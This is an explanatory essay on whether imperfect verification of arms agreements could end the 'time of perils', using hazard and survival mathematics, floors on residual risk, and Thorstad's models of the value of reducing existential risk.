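# Can imperfect verification end the time of perils? How small failure rates compound over centuries

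## The question and the quantities it needs

The time of perils hypothesis is the view that humanity now faces a high risk of existential catastrophe, and that the risk will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The predicted fall matters because humanity cannot expect a very long future if the risk is high and stays high, as the philosopher William MacAskill notes in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020).

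One of several proposed ways to reduce the risk is verified cooperation, in which rivals stop endangering each other because each can check what the others do. But inspectors will sometimes miss a violation, and a failure that is rare in any one century becomes likely over enough centuries. Whether verified cooperation would end the time of perils or only delay the catastrophe depends on how often the checking fails with disastrous results, and on whether such failures keep getting rarer.

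### Where the hypothesis comes from

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) that on many planets life forms, intelligence evolves, and science then gives the inhabitants unprecedented power to save and take lives. Some civilizations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. Sagan listed nuclear weapons, the greenhouse effect and the combination of biological warfare with molecular biology among the dangers humans had created for themselves, and he thought technologies then in development would probably add to the list. He estimated that the critical period would last a few centuries. Besides limits, he saw settling other worlds as a protection, since a disaster on one planet would probably leave the rest untouched.

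The moral philosopher Derek Parfit held a similar view. He wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that humanity, if it acts wisely, "will survive its most dangerous and decisive period". MacAskill, who collects these passages, notes that Parfit's written work asserts the claim without arguing for it. The one argument MacAskill finds, from a 2015 talk, is that no single period will be so critical once people have spread through space, which is close to Sagan's argument.

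Another philosopher, Toby Ord, gives the fullest statement in *The Precipice* (2020). He dates the start of the period to the first atomic bomb, when the threat from humanity itself overtook the threat from nature. His best guess is that the risk to humanity was about 1 in 100 during the twentieth century and is about 1 in 6 during this one, though he warns that such figures cannot be precise. He expects the risk to keep rising each century if humanity's power keeps growing faster than its wisdom.

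Ord concludes from these numbers that the period cannot last long, because either people will reduce the risk or a catastrophe will happen. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have a 48% chance of surviving four centuries and a 16% chance of surviving ten. This reasoning shows that humanity cannot survive a high risk for long, but not that the risk will fall. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad regards the predicted fall as a questionable empirical assumption and argues that the support for it is weak. (In his own calculations, including a simple model in which the risk never changes, he uses 20% a century as the pessimist's figure, which is close to Ord's estimate and to the median of 19% that participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave for human extinction by 2100.) Anyone who believes the hypothesis therefore has to name something that would lower the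 risk and keep it low.

### Rivalry, and the case for checking

Much of the danger in these accounts comes from states that arm against one another. Ord's main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. On its worst day, an American warship dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine had no radio contact, and its captain, thinking that war might already have begun, ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. The political officer consented. On any of the other three submarines in the group, his consent would have been enough to fire it, but B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord puts the chance that the crisis would have grown into a nuclear war between the superpowers at 10% to 50%, though he thinks it far from certain that such a war would have ended humanity. The episode is instructive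 because both Kennedy and Khrushchev were trying hard to avoid a war.

Ord thinks the American and Russian arsenals still account for most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons. The last treaty limiting those arsenals expired in February 2026 (Lewis and Stein 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*), leaving the two countries without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades. At the end of September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

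States that do not want a war still prepare for one, partly because of the security dilemma, a term that goes back to the political scientist John Herz. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz 1950) described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each gathers power to protect itself from the others, which makes the others feel less safe and gather more. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gave the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet of that size threatened every country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off. Uncertainty about each other's intentions is enough to create this problem, even when neither side is an aggressor.

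Verification can reduce that uncertainty. If each side can see that the other is keeping to an agreed limit, it has less reason to arm out of fear. Jervis argued that inspection can ease the dilemma when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does, because it relieves present worries and gives warning of future ones. But he pointed out that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will not turn aggressive later.

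Coe and Vaynman (2019) make a stronger case for verification in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They argue that with enough monitoring, each side would detect the other's cheating at once and respond, so neither would need to trust the other and hostile aims would not matter. But states seldom make such agreements, they argue, because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal too much for the other to accept. For example, inspectors who can confirm that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how best to attack it. If they are right, states will often settle for less checking than the technology allows, or for none, and the agreements they do sign will leave some room for undetected cheating.

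### Hazard and survival

The central quantity is the hazard: the chance that an existential catastrophe happens in a given period, such as a year or a century, provided that none has happened before. To survive several periods, humanity has to survive each of them in turn, so the chance of surviving all of them is a product. If the hazards in successive periods are h₁, h₂ and so on up to hₙ, then

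chance of surviving n periods = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

When the hazard is h in every period, this becomes (1 − h)ⁿ. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the hazards over the same periods, h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability.

Some estimates are yearly and others cover a century, and dividing or multiplying by 100 converts between them only roughly. To survive a century is to survive a hundred years one after another. If H is the hazard for the century and h the constant yearly hazard that matches it, then 1 − H = (1 − h)¹⁰⁰, and so

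h = 1 − (1 − H)^(1/100).

For H = 20% this gives about 0.223% a year. Dividing by 100 would have given 0.2% a year, which compounds to only 18% over the century. The difference is negligible for small hazards, since 1% a century corresponds to 0.01005% a year. Multiplying an annual hazard by 100 to get the hazard per century can be badly wrong, because 1% a year compounds to 63% a century, not 100%.

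A *verification regime* consists of the rules, instruments and inspectors that parties use to check compliance with an agreement, and the responses that follow when they find something. Its *miss rate* is the chance that it fails to detect an attempted violation in time for anyone to stop it, so a discovery that comes after the forbidden weapon is ready counts as a miss. A *false alarm* is a signal of violation when the party has complied. Coe and Vaynman's formal model allows misses but rules out false alarms, which simplifies the analysis. Real inspectors can make both mistakes, and an unfounded accusation can also damage an agreement.

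The *residual hazard* is the hazard that remains while a verification regime is in place. It depends partly on the miss rate; a miss rate of 10% means that one attempted violation in ten gets through. It also depends on how often anyone attempts a violation and how often a successful one ends in catastrophe. A regime with a high miss rate could therefore leave a tiny residual hazard if hardly anyone tried to cheat, while constant attempts could make the hazard large even if the miss rate were very low.

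### Why a small constant hazard is not small enough

Suppose that a verification regime reduces the hazard from 20% a century to 1%. (These figures, like those in the table below, are illustrative, not estimates.) The chance of surviving the next ten centuries rises from 11% to 90%, but the chance of surviving 100 centuries is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A further tenfold reduction, to 0.1% a century, raises the chance of surviving 100 centuries to 90%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

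| Constant hazard per century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.00000002% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Each entry on the table's diagonal is the same 37%. Cutting a constant hazard by a factor of ten only makes the chance of survival take about ten times as long to fall to that level. Ten thousand centuries is a million years, which Ord gives as the typical lifespan of a mammalian species. The Earth should stay habitable for about a thousand times longer.

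So the residual hazard in a regime's first century determines rather little about the distant future. It matters more whether the hazard then keeps falling towards zero or stops at a floor, a positive level below which it never goes.

In *What is existential security*, Aird (2020) quotes Ord's example of a hazard that keeps falling. It starts at 1% a century and shrinks by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. Multiplying the survival chances for every century gives a little over a 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the hazard stayed at 1%, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. Ord thinks the continued decline may be easier than it sounds. Better institutions, or a better understanding of the risks, would lower the hazard in this century and many later ones, and there may eventually be no new dangerous technologies left to develop.

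If the hazard in Ord's example falls in the same way but stops at 0.1% a century, it reaches that floor after 22 centuries. Until then the two cases are identical, with a 91% chance of survival in each. After a further thousand centuries, the chance is still about 90% without the floor, but 34% and still falling towards zero with it. For more than two thousand years, nobody could tell the two cases apart by watching the hazard alone. They would have to know why it was falling and whether the cause would last.

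This complicates one hopeful argument. The EA Forum entry *Time of perils* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects the rate of catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries, partly because advanced technology could make policies extremely stable. The same AI police systems, for example, might enforce treaties against war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Such stability would prevent backsliding, but it would also preserve the systems' failure rate. Unless that rate is zero or people keep improving the systems, the rate of catastrophe would level off above zero.

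A floor on annual risk does not always make catastrophe nearly certain, because the future may be finite. In Aird's example, a hazard of 1 in 100 trillion per year lasts for a trillion years, until the last stars die, and the total risk is only about 1%. Whether a given floor is low enough depends on how long a future people want to protect and what chance of losing it they will accept.

Judging a particular verification regime therefore takes several steps:

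1. Test whether the hazards add up to a finite total over all future time, as they must if humanity is to have any chance of escaping catastrophe for good.
2. Choose a standard, meaning how low the residual hazard has to be and for how many centuries.
3. Turn the miss rate into a rate of catastrophe, using the frequency of attempted violations and the chance that a missed one proves disastrous.
4. Add the danger from false alarms and from years in which no agreement is in force.
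5. Work out how far additional independent checks would lower the miss rate, and look for weaknesses that the checks share.
6. Calculate how fast verification would have to improve to meet the standard.
7. Ask how much the historical record can establish about the residual hazard.
8. Carry the whole calculation through for a definite case, such as an agreement on large AI training runs.

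## How to test for an exit: whether total future risk stays finite

Humanity has some chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe if the hazards over all future centuries add up to a finite sum. If the sum grows without limit, that chance is zero, even if each century's hazard is tiny.

### The test and its proof

Because the chance of surviving n centuries is a product, its logarithm is a sum:

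−ln(chance of surviving n centuries) = −ln(1 − h₁) − ln(1 − h₂) − … − ln(1 − hₙ).

The proof compares each term on the right with the hazard itself. For any h that is at least 0 and less than 1,

h ≤ −ln(1 − h) ≤ h/(1 − h).

The proof starts with the area under the curve 1/x from x = 1 − h to x = 1, which is −ln(1 − h). This region is h wide, and its height is always between 1 and 1/(1 − h), so its area is between h and h/(1 − h).

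1. Suppose the hazards add up to infinity. By the left-hand bound, the chance of surviving n centuries is at most exp(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows.
2. Suppose instead that the sum is finite. Then the hazards tend to zero, so from some century onwards they all stay below 1/2. From there on h/(1 − h) is at most 2h, so by the right-hand bound the terms −ln(1 − h) have a finite sum too. The chance of surviving all those later centuries is therefore above zero.
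3. Only finitely many centuries come before that point, and humanity has some chance of surviving each of them unless one of the hazards equals 1. Multiplying by those chances cannot bring the result down to zero.

Whether total future risk stays finite therefore depends only on the distant future. Changing the hazards of the first thousand centuries would not change whether the sum is finite, unless it made catastrophe certain in one of those centuries.

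The proof does not assume that outcomes in different centuries are independent. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) objects to comparing nuclear war to repeated coin flips because human choices are connected. It argues that war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban crisis had brought it so close in 1962. That is a good reason to doubt that the hazard is constant, but the formula still holds because each hazard is defined as the chance of catastrophe given survival up to then.

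Economists often treat time as continuous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write δ for the hazard rate at each moment, which makes the chance of surviving until time T

S = exp(−∫δ dt),

where the integral runs from now until T. They state the same test in this form: survival is possible if and only if the integral stays finite over all time. A constant rate of δ per century corresponds to a hazard of 1 − exp(−δ) for the century, so a 20% hazard matches a rate of about 0.223. Statisticians meet the finite case when they study lifetimes. As Belzile, Davison and colleagues explain in *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a cumulative hazard that never reaches infinity leaves a positive probability of surviving indefinitely, which is sometimes known as the cure fraction.

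### Which declines are fast enough

A constant hazard fails the test, since a fixed amount added to itself forever has no limit. A hazard that shrinks by a constant factor each year passes. If it is 1% this year and halves every year, the sum is 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which never exceeds 2%. The Strategist reports an argument by some opponents of nuclear weapons that even halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero, so the odds must eventually turn against humanity. This does not follow, because the yearly risks can all stay above zero while their sum stays small. The same article quotes a calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb: if the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the total for all time is only 5%. (Hazards that start at h and are multiplied each year by a constant factor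 b add up to h/(1 − b), which here is 0.01/0.2.) *The Probability of Nuclear War* (Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues, 1989) shows more generally that a constant yearly reduction factor keeps the eventual probability of war below 1, whatever the starting probability.

The harder cases are hazards that decline forever, but more and more slowly. Suppose the hazard rate at time t is c/t, where c is a constant and the clock starts at t = 1. The integral up to time T is c × ln T, which has no limit, and the chance of surviving until T is

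exp(−c × ln T) = T^(−c).

Lifetimes with this hazard follow a Pareto distribution, a kind of power law, as Cook (2012) notes in *The Lindy effect*. Catastrophe is certain but may take an extremely long time to arrive. With c = 0.2, the chance of surviving to time T halves each time T grows 32-fold. Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse a society that gives up some consumption for safety. In one borderline case, its hazard eventually falls like 1/t, so catastrophe is still certain even though the society keeps getting safer.

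A slightly faster decline passes the test. If the hazard rate is c/t^κ, its integral over all time is finite only when κ exceeds 1, and then equals c/(κ − 1). The table compares five illustrative paths that all start at 20% a century, where n is the century's number.

| Hazard in century n | After 10 centuries | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (constant) | 11% | 0.00000002% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 |
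| 20%/n | 54% | 34% | 22% | 14% | 0 |
| 20%/n^1.1 | 57% | 41% | 32% | 26% | 12% |
| 20%/n² | 72% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Halves each century | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The second and third rows are hard to tell apart for a long time. In the hundredth century their hazards are 0.2% and 0.13%, and both are still falling. But catastrophe is certain in the second row, while the third has a 12% chance of surviving forever.

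The description of safety in *What is existential security* needs to be stricter. It requires risk that either trends downwards indefinitely or is extremely low and roughly stable. The path 20%/n trends downwards indefinitely, but its total risk still grows without limit.

Safeguards that keep improving can also fail if the danger they guard against grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is proportional to the product of a technology factor, which grows as (1 + t)^k, and a safety factor, which falls as (1 + t)^(−2). The product is (1 + t)^(k − 2), and its integral over all future time is finite only if k is below 1. In a verification regime, a miss rate that fell as 1/t² would therefore not be enough if attempted violations grew in proportion to t, because the product of the two would fall only as 1/t, and the integral of 1/t is infinite.

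### Years at risk

A finite total risk can still be large. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) offers a convenient way to express its size. He asks what anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilization, would need to last forever, and calls a sequence of yearly survival probabilities "survivable" if their infinite product, the chance of lasting forever, is above zero.

In his main example the probability of surviving the first year is p, and in later years it is p^b, then p^(b²), then p^(b³) and so on, where b is at least 0 and less than 1. Raising a probability to a power below 1 brings it closer to 1, so each year is safer than the last. When the yearly probabilities are multiplied, the exponents add up to 1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b), and the chance of surviving forever is

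P = p^(1/(1 − b)).

Eubanks calls y = 1/(1 − b) the *years at risk*. The total risk over an infinite future is exactly equal to the risk over y years at the first year's level. If b is 0.6, surviving forever is as likely as surviving two and a half years at that level.

The same measure works in centuries. In Ord's example, a hazard of 1% shrinks by a tenth each century, so b = 0.9 and there are ten centuries at risk. The chance of survival is therefore 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If a hazard of 20% halves each century, there are two centuries at risk and the chance is 0.8², or 64%. The table shows 65% because the hazard itself halves there, while in Eubanks's sequence the logarithm of the survival chance halves. For any other survivable sequence, Eubanks defines the years at risk as ln P / ln P₁, where P₁ is the chance of surviving the first year.

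By this measure, some paths that pass the test are nearly worthless. For a hazard that falls roughly like 1/n^(1 + ε), Eubanks's formula gives at least 1/ε periods at risk. If ε is 0.01 and the first century's hazard is 20%, humanity faces the equivalent of at least 100 centuries at 20% risk each, and its chance of surviving forever is at most 2 in 10 billion.

### A hazard with a floor

The most important way to fail the test is to improve quickly and then stop. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, models declining risk with the formula

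r(t) = r₀ × exp(−λt) + r∞.

Here r₀ sets the size of the part that declines, λ sets how fast it declines, and r∞ is the level the risk approaches. If r∞ is above zero, it is a floor on the risk.

In an illustrative case, r₀ is 20% a century and λ is ln 2, so the declining part halves each century, with the first century counted as t = 0. With no floor, the hazards are 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to 40%. The bounds from the proof put the chance of surviving forever between 63% and 67%, and multiplying the survival chances for each century gives 65%. Nearly all the danger comes early, with the first four centuries contributing 37.5 of the 40 percentage points.

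Adding a floor of 0.1% a century raises the first century's hazard only from 20% to 20.1% and lowers the chance of surviving ten centuries from 65% to 64%. But from the ninth century on, the floor is the larger part of the hazard, and it never goes away. The chance of survival is 59% after 100 centuries, about 24% after 1,000, and about 3 in 100,000 after 10,000. It would barely help if the declining part fell faster. Even if that part vanished immediately, the floor alone would leave a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries.

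There are several reasons to expect a floor on risk. The cryptographer Martin Hellman argues in *Nuclear War* that abolishing every nuclear weapon would not remove the danger, because people will always know how to build more and would be under great pressure to do so in a war. Eubanks points out that extra copies of something protect it forever only if no single event has a constant chance of destroying them all.

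Improvement that keeps slowing down can also put a floor under the hazard. Avenhaus and colleagues found that the eventual probability of nuclear war goes to 1 if the yearly reduction itself shrinks at a constant rate. If a regime cuts a 20% hazard by half in one century, by a quarter in the next, by an eighth in the one after, and so on, the hazard levels off at about 5.8%.

Natural catastrophes also set a minimum level of risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave them out of their definition of survival, and cite an estimate that their annual chance of causing human extinction is below 1 in 870,000. At that upper limit, the hazard would be about 0.011% a century, and if it never fell, natural catastrophes alone would eventually make extinction certain. Verification can't prevent events such as asteroid impacts, so it makes sense to apply the test to the hazard that a verification regime is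 supposed to control.

The hazard may have a floor even if estimates of it keep falling. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that things that have lasted longer can have longer expected futures even when their hazard is constant, as long as its level is uncertain. Suppose the hazard is either 1% or 0.01% a century forever, with equal probability. The average is about 0.5%. If humanity then survives 1,000 centuries, the higher figure becomes very unlikely, and the estimate falls to about 0.01%. The estimate has dropped fifty-fold although the hazard hasn't changed, and both possibilities still fail the test.

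The safest procedure is to apply the test to each possible path separately, then weight the results by each path's probability. Someone who thinks the 0.1% floor in the worked example is as likely to exist as not should put the chance of surviving forever at half of 65%, or about 33%. Almost all of humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 centuries would come from the possibility that the floor does not exist.

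### What a floor does to the value of the future

Muñoz Morán mainly studies the value of the future. He focuses on extinction and assumes that nothing of value happens after it. The expected value of the future is then the sum, over all periods, of each period's value multiplied by the chance that humanity survives it. He shows that this sum is finite, even in a universe that lasts forever, if the risk settles at any level above zero.

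The result depends on how value grows. Muñoz Morán proves it for value that stays constant, grows in proportion to time or any fixed power of time, or follows an S-shaped curve up to a cap. With a floor under the risk, the chance of survival eventually shrinks by a constant factor each period, which outweighs growth at any fixed power of time. He notes that the proof fails if risk decays exponentially to zero, or if value grows exponentially without a cap. The floor in the worked example is so low that value growing by just over 0.1% a century would make the sum infinite. Muñoz Morán thinks there are good reasons to expect a cap, such as the limited amount of matter within human reach.

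A regime with a floor on risk can still protect a very large, though finite, amount of value. For a constant risk r, his formula gives (1 − r)/r times the value of one period if every period is worth the same. At 0.1% a century, that is 999 centuries' worth. If value grows with the cube of time, as in some models of expansion through space, the same risk gives about 6 trillion times the value of the first century. How much such a regime is worth therefore depends largely on how value grows.

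An infinite expected value does not show that humanity has any chance of lasting forever. If the risk in century n is 20%/n, the chance of survival falls so slowly that the expected number of centuries survived is infinite, yet catastrophe is eventually certain. The finite-sum test shows only whether there is a chance of permanent escape, not whether the expected value is infinite.

### Three verdicts

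One objection is that nobody needs an infinite future. The stars will burn out, and few people would call a treaty a failure because it broke down after a billion years. The Strategist makes a version of this objection. It questions whether anyone can know what people will value in 8,000 years, and argues that people today owe later generations roughly equal chances of survival, which does not require eliminating all risk.

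The objection is correct that failing the test need not be a disaster, because a low enough floor on risk per century adds little total risk over a finite future. But it isn't enough for each generation to have the same chance of survival, since a constant risk of 20% a century would meet that standard. A usable standard must also specify a number of centuries and a chance of surviving them all.

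This leaves three possible verdicts on a verification regime:

- A *permanent exit* is a hazard that falls fast enough for its sum over all future time to be finite, so that the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is above zero.
- An *exit for a horizon* is a hazard low enough to give a chosen chance of survival over a stated number of centuries.
- A *reprieve* is a fall in the hazard that meets neither standard.

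Suppose a regime counts as an exit if it gives at least an even chance of surviving to a chosen horizon. The worked example with the floor is an exit over 100 centuries, with a 59% chance of survival. Over 1,000 centuries the chance is only 24%, so the same regime is a reprieve. A claim that such a regime ends the time of perils therefore has to specify the horizon.

A permanent exit can also be too risky over a particular period. Without the floor, the example passes the finite-sum test, but its 20% hazard in the first century means it doesn't meet a standard of 90% survival over even one century. If humanity survived ten centuries on that path, the total remaining risk would be about 0.04%. With the floor, the chance of catastrophe over the next thousand centuries alone would be 63%.

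## Choosing a standard: how low the remaining risk must be, and for how long

Whether a regime counts as an exit from the time of perils depends on how many centuries it must cover and what chance of survival is good enough. People use the time of perils hypothesis to argue that surviving the next few centuries would secure an enormously valuable future, so one way to set the standard is to ask how low the later risk must be for that to be true. *High risk, low reward* calculates this.

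### What the hypothesis needs

Thorstad's simplest model gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20%, that is only four centuries' worth. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in later centuries, is worth fv, whatever r is. Halving a 20% risk lowers the chance of extinction by more than halving a 2% risk does, but the future it protects will probably be shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing the risk completely for several centuries adds only that many centuries' worth of value if the old risk then returns, so a verification regime that worked perfectly for 300 years and then collapsed would add three centuries' worth.

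To represent a time of perils, Thorstad uses three quantities:

- N is the number of perilous centuries, counting this one.
- r is the risk in each of them.
- r_l is the lower risk in every century after that.

The expected value of the future becomes

V = [1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × v(1 − r_l)/r_l.

This is a weighted average of two worlds, one stuck at the perilous risk forever and one that is already safe. The weight on the safe world, (1 − r)^N, is the chance of getting through the perilous period. Thorstad writes V_SAFE for the value of the safe world, v(1 − r_l)/r_l. Cutting this century's risk by the fraction f is then worth

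fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) × f × V_SAFE.

The first term is at most fv. Thorstad calls the second term the "crucial factor". The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Humanity then survives the other N − 1 perilous centuries with probability (1 − r)^(N−1), and gains V_SAFE if it does.

Thorstad assumes a risk of 20% per century during the time of perils and calculates how many centuries' worth of value a 10% cut in this century's risk would add.

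| Risk per century after the perilous period | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, the risk afterwards hardly matters, because humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving that long. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive, while the second would do better to enjoy the time left.

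If the perilous period is short, the later risk matters a lot. If a regime left a 1% risk per century, this century's risk reduction would be worth at most 1.6 centuries, and Thorstad finds it very hard to see how any refinement of the model could then make the reduction enormously valuable. Growth in value makes a low remaining risk even more important. If each century's value grows with the square of time, the value of the safe world is roughly proportional to 1/r_l³, where r_l is the remaining risk per century, so lowering that risk from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the value about a thousandfold.

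The table shows the value of making one century safer, though, not the value of the regime itself. For an action that cuts the risk in every century by the same fraction, Thorstad's formula is f/(1 − f) × v/r. A regime that permanently lowered the risk from 20% to 1%, starting now, would be worth 95 centuries. That would be an extraordinary achievement for a treaty, but it would leave an expected future of only 99 centuries, and believers in the hypothesis usually have millions in mind.

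Thorstad doubts that international unity could reduce the risk nearly enough. He estimates that uniting the largest countries would multiply the number of people each government cares about by at most twenty, making existential risk at most twenty times as important to each government. But his estimate covers only how much governments care. Verification could reduce the danger even if they cared no more about humanity than before, by giving frightened rivals less reason to arm.

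A high remaining risk might also weaken support for the regime. Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that people can partly or fully offset the risk of their own death by having children, but that the risk of human extinction always makes them discount the future more. If this is right, people who expect humanity to die out have less reason to pay for inspections that mainly benefit later generations.

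### Setting a horizon

Expected value is a poor standard for judging an exit from the perilous period, because a small chance of a very long future can outweigh a good chance of a long one. Suppose one regime ends the period after two centuries and leaves a risk of 0.1% a century, while another takes twelve centuries and leaves 0.01%. (These figures, and later ones in this section without a named source, are illustrative.) If the risk during the perilous period is 20% a century, Thorstad's formula gives an expected value of 641 centuries for the first regime and 691 for the second. But humanity has a 64% chance of reaching safety under the first regime and only a 7% chance under the second.

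The alternative is to choose a chance of survival and a number of centuries directly. Let ε be the chance of catastrophe that people will accept, and let H now stand for the number of centuries in the horizon. To keep the chance of survival, (1 − h)^H, at 1 − ε or more, a constant hazard h must be at most about

h = −ln(1 − ε)/H.

The rule is exact for a continuous hazard rate, but it allows very slightly too much risk when applied to a hazard per century. The table gives the exact limits.

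| Horizon | 50% chance of survival | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 centuries | 6.7% | 1.05% | 0.10% |
| 100 centuries | 0.69% | 0.105% | 0.010% |
| 1,000 centuries | 0.069% | 0.0105% | 0.0010% |
| 10,000 centuries | 0.0069% | 0.00105% | 0.00010% |

A 90% chance of surviving 100 centuries (roughly twice the time since people invented writing) requires a risk of about 0.1% a century. A regime that left a risk of 1% a century would meet the same standard for only ten centuries.

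If the hazard h varies from century to century, the rule limits its total. For a 90% chance of survival, the sum of −ln(1 − h) over all 100 centuries must not exceed 0.105. A 5% hazard in the first century would use up almost half of this allowance, and the hazard in the other 99 centuries would have to average about 0.055%.

Dangers that the regime does not control count against the same allowance. If engineered diseases released by terrorists added 0.05% a century, a regime that only restrained states would have to keep the remaining risk from the dangers it controls to about 0.055%. Anyone who sets a standard for a treaty therefore has to decide whether it applies only to the dangers the treaty covers or to everything that could end humanity's prospects.

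### Comparison with natural risks

Natural extinction risk is a useful benchmark, because humanity has lived with it from the start. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to estimate how high that risk could be. If the chance of extinction is μ a year, the chance of lasting t years is about e^(−μt), so a high μ would make a long record of survival very unlikely. At 1 in 87,000 a year, *Homo sapiens* would have had only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years. Applying the same 10% criterion to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, gives 1 in 870,000 a year, the limit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. The true rate could be much lower than either figure.

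One objection is that only survivors can look back at their record, so a long record might be due to luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how a species might become able to study its own past. If that ability arises by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias raises the bounds by less than a factor of two, because a species that faced a high risk and still produced scientists would usually have done so quickly, and they would have found only a short history. The bias becomes severe only if the ability takes a long and nearly fixed time to develop, which the researchers consider implausible.

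At that limit, about 0.011% a century, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving 100 centuries, an 89% chance of surviving 1,000 and a 32% chance of surviving 10,000. A standard of 90% survival over 100 centuries allows an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 95,000, roughly nine times that limit. A regime could therefore meet the standard and still pose more risk than all natural hazards combined.

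This suggests two reasonable targets for the risk remaining under a verification regime. A risk of 0.1% a century would give humanity good odds over 100 centuries. A risk of 0.01% a century would be about equal to the upper limit on natural risk. Reducing it much further would do little for humanity's overall chances unless natural risks were far below that limit or people had learned to prevent them.

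Humanity's long record of survival is not evidence that a regime meets either target. The bound derived from that record applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they cannot give a similar guarantee for nuclear war, biological warfare or climate change. The bound also covers only extinction, while a regime's targets must also cover other permanent losses of humanity's prospects.

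### Uncertainty about the floor

Nobody knows how low a verification regime would bring the risk, and this uncertainty makes the expected future longer than the average risk would imply. Suppose the risk has a 90% chance of settling at 1% a century and a 10% chance of settling at 0.01%. The expected number of further centuries is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 9,999, or about 1,090, and 1,000 of those come from the less likely possibility. A certain risk of 0.9%, the average of the two, would give only 110 centuries. With a perilous period of two centuries, Thorstad's 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 17 centuries, slightly more than if the later risk were certain to be 0.1%.

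Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, turns this into a general objection to Thorstad. He argues that showing the time of perils hypothesis is probably false doesn't show that the stakes are low, because even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. He draws on a 2010 paper by Ord and colleagues, who argued that when a calculation gives a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much larger.

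For the future to keep an enormous expected value, the estimated risk in century n only needs to fall in proportion to 1/n, and expecting such a decline is not wildly overconfident. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* first objected that everybody has to assign a vanishingly small probability to something, so who looks overconfident depends on how one asks the question, but later withdrew the objection.

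Not knowing the hazard can produce exactly this decline. Someone who believes that the hazard is constant but considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely should put the chance of surviving n centuries at 1/(n + 1). If humanity does survive them, that person should put the hazard in the next century at 1/(n + 2). The expected number of centuries survived is infinite, but the chance of surviving even 100 is about 1%.

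Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, answers that even 1% may be far too generous. The versions of the hypothesis that imply an enormous future combine four claims:

1. Existential risk is now very high, perhaps 10–20% this century.
2. It will fall sharply within a few centuries.
3. It will fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000.
4. It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

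Thorstad argues that there are countless incompatible stories about the far future, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He sees no need to give it a 1% chance just because so much would be at stake. He thinks defenders of the time of perils hypothesis must therefore give evidence that it is more likely than most such stories. He adds that they can't keep asking for a 1% chance for each claim they need, because three independent claims with a 1% chance each have only a one in a million chance of all being true.

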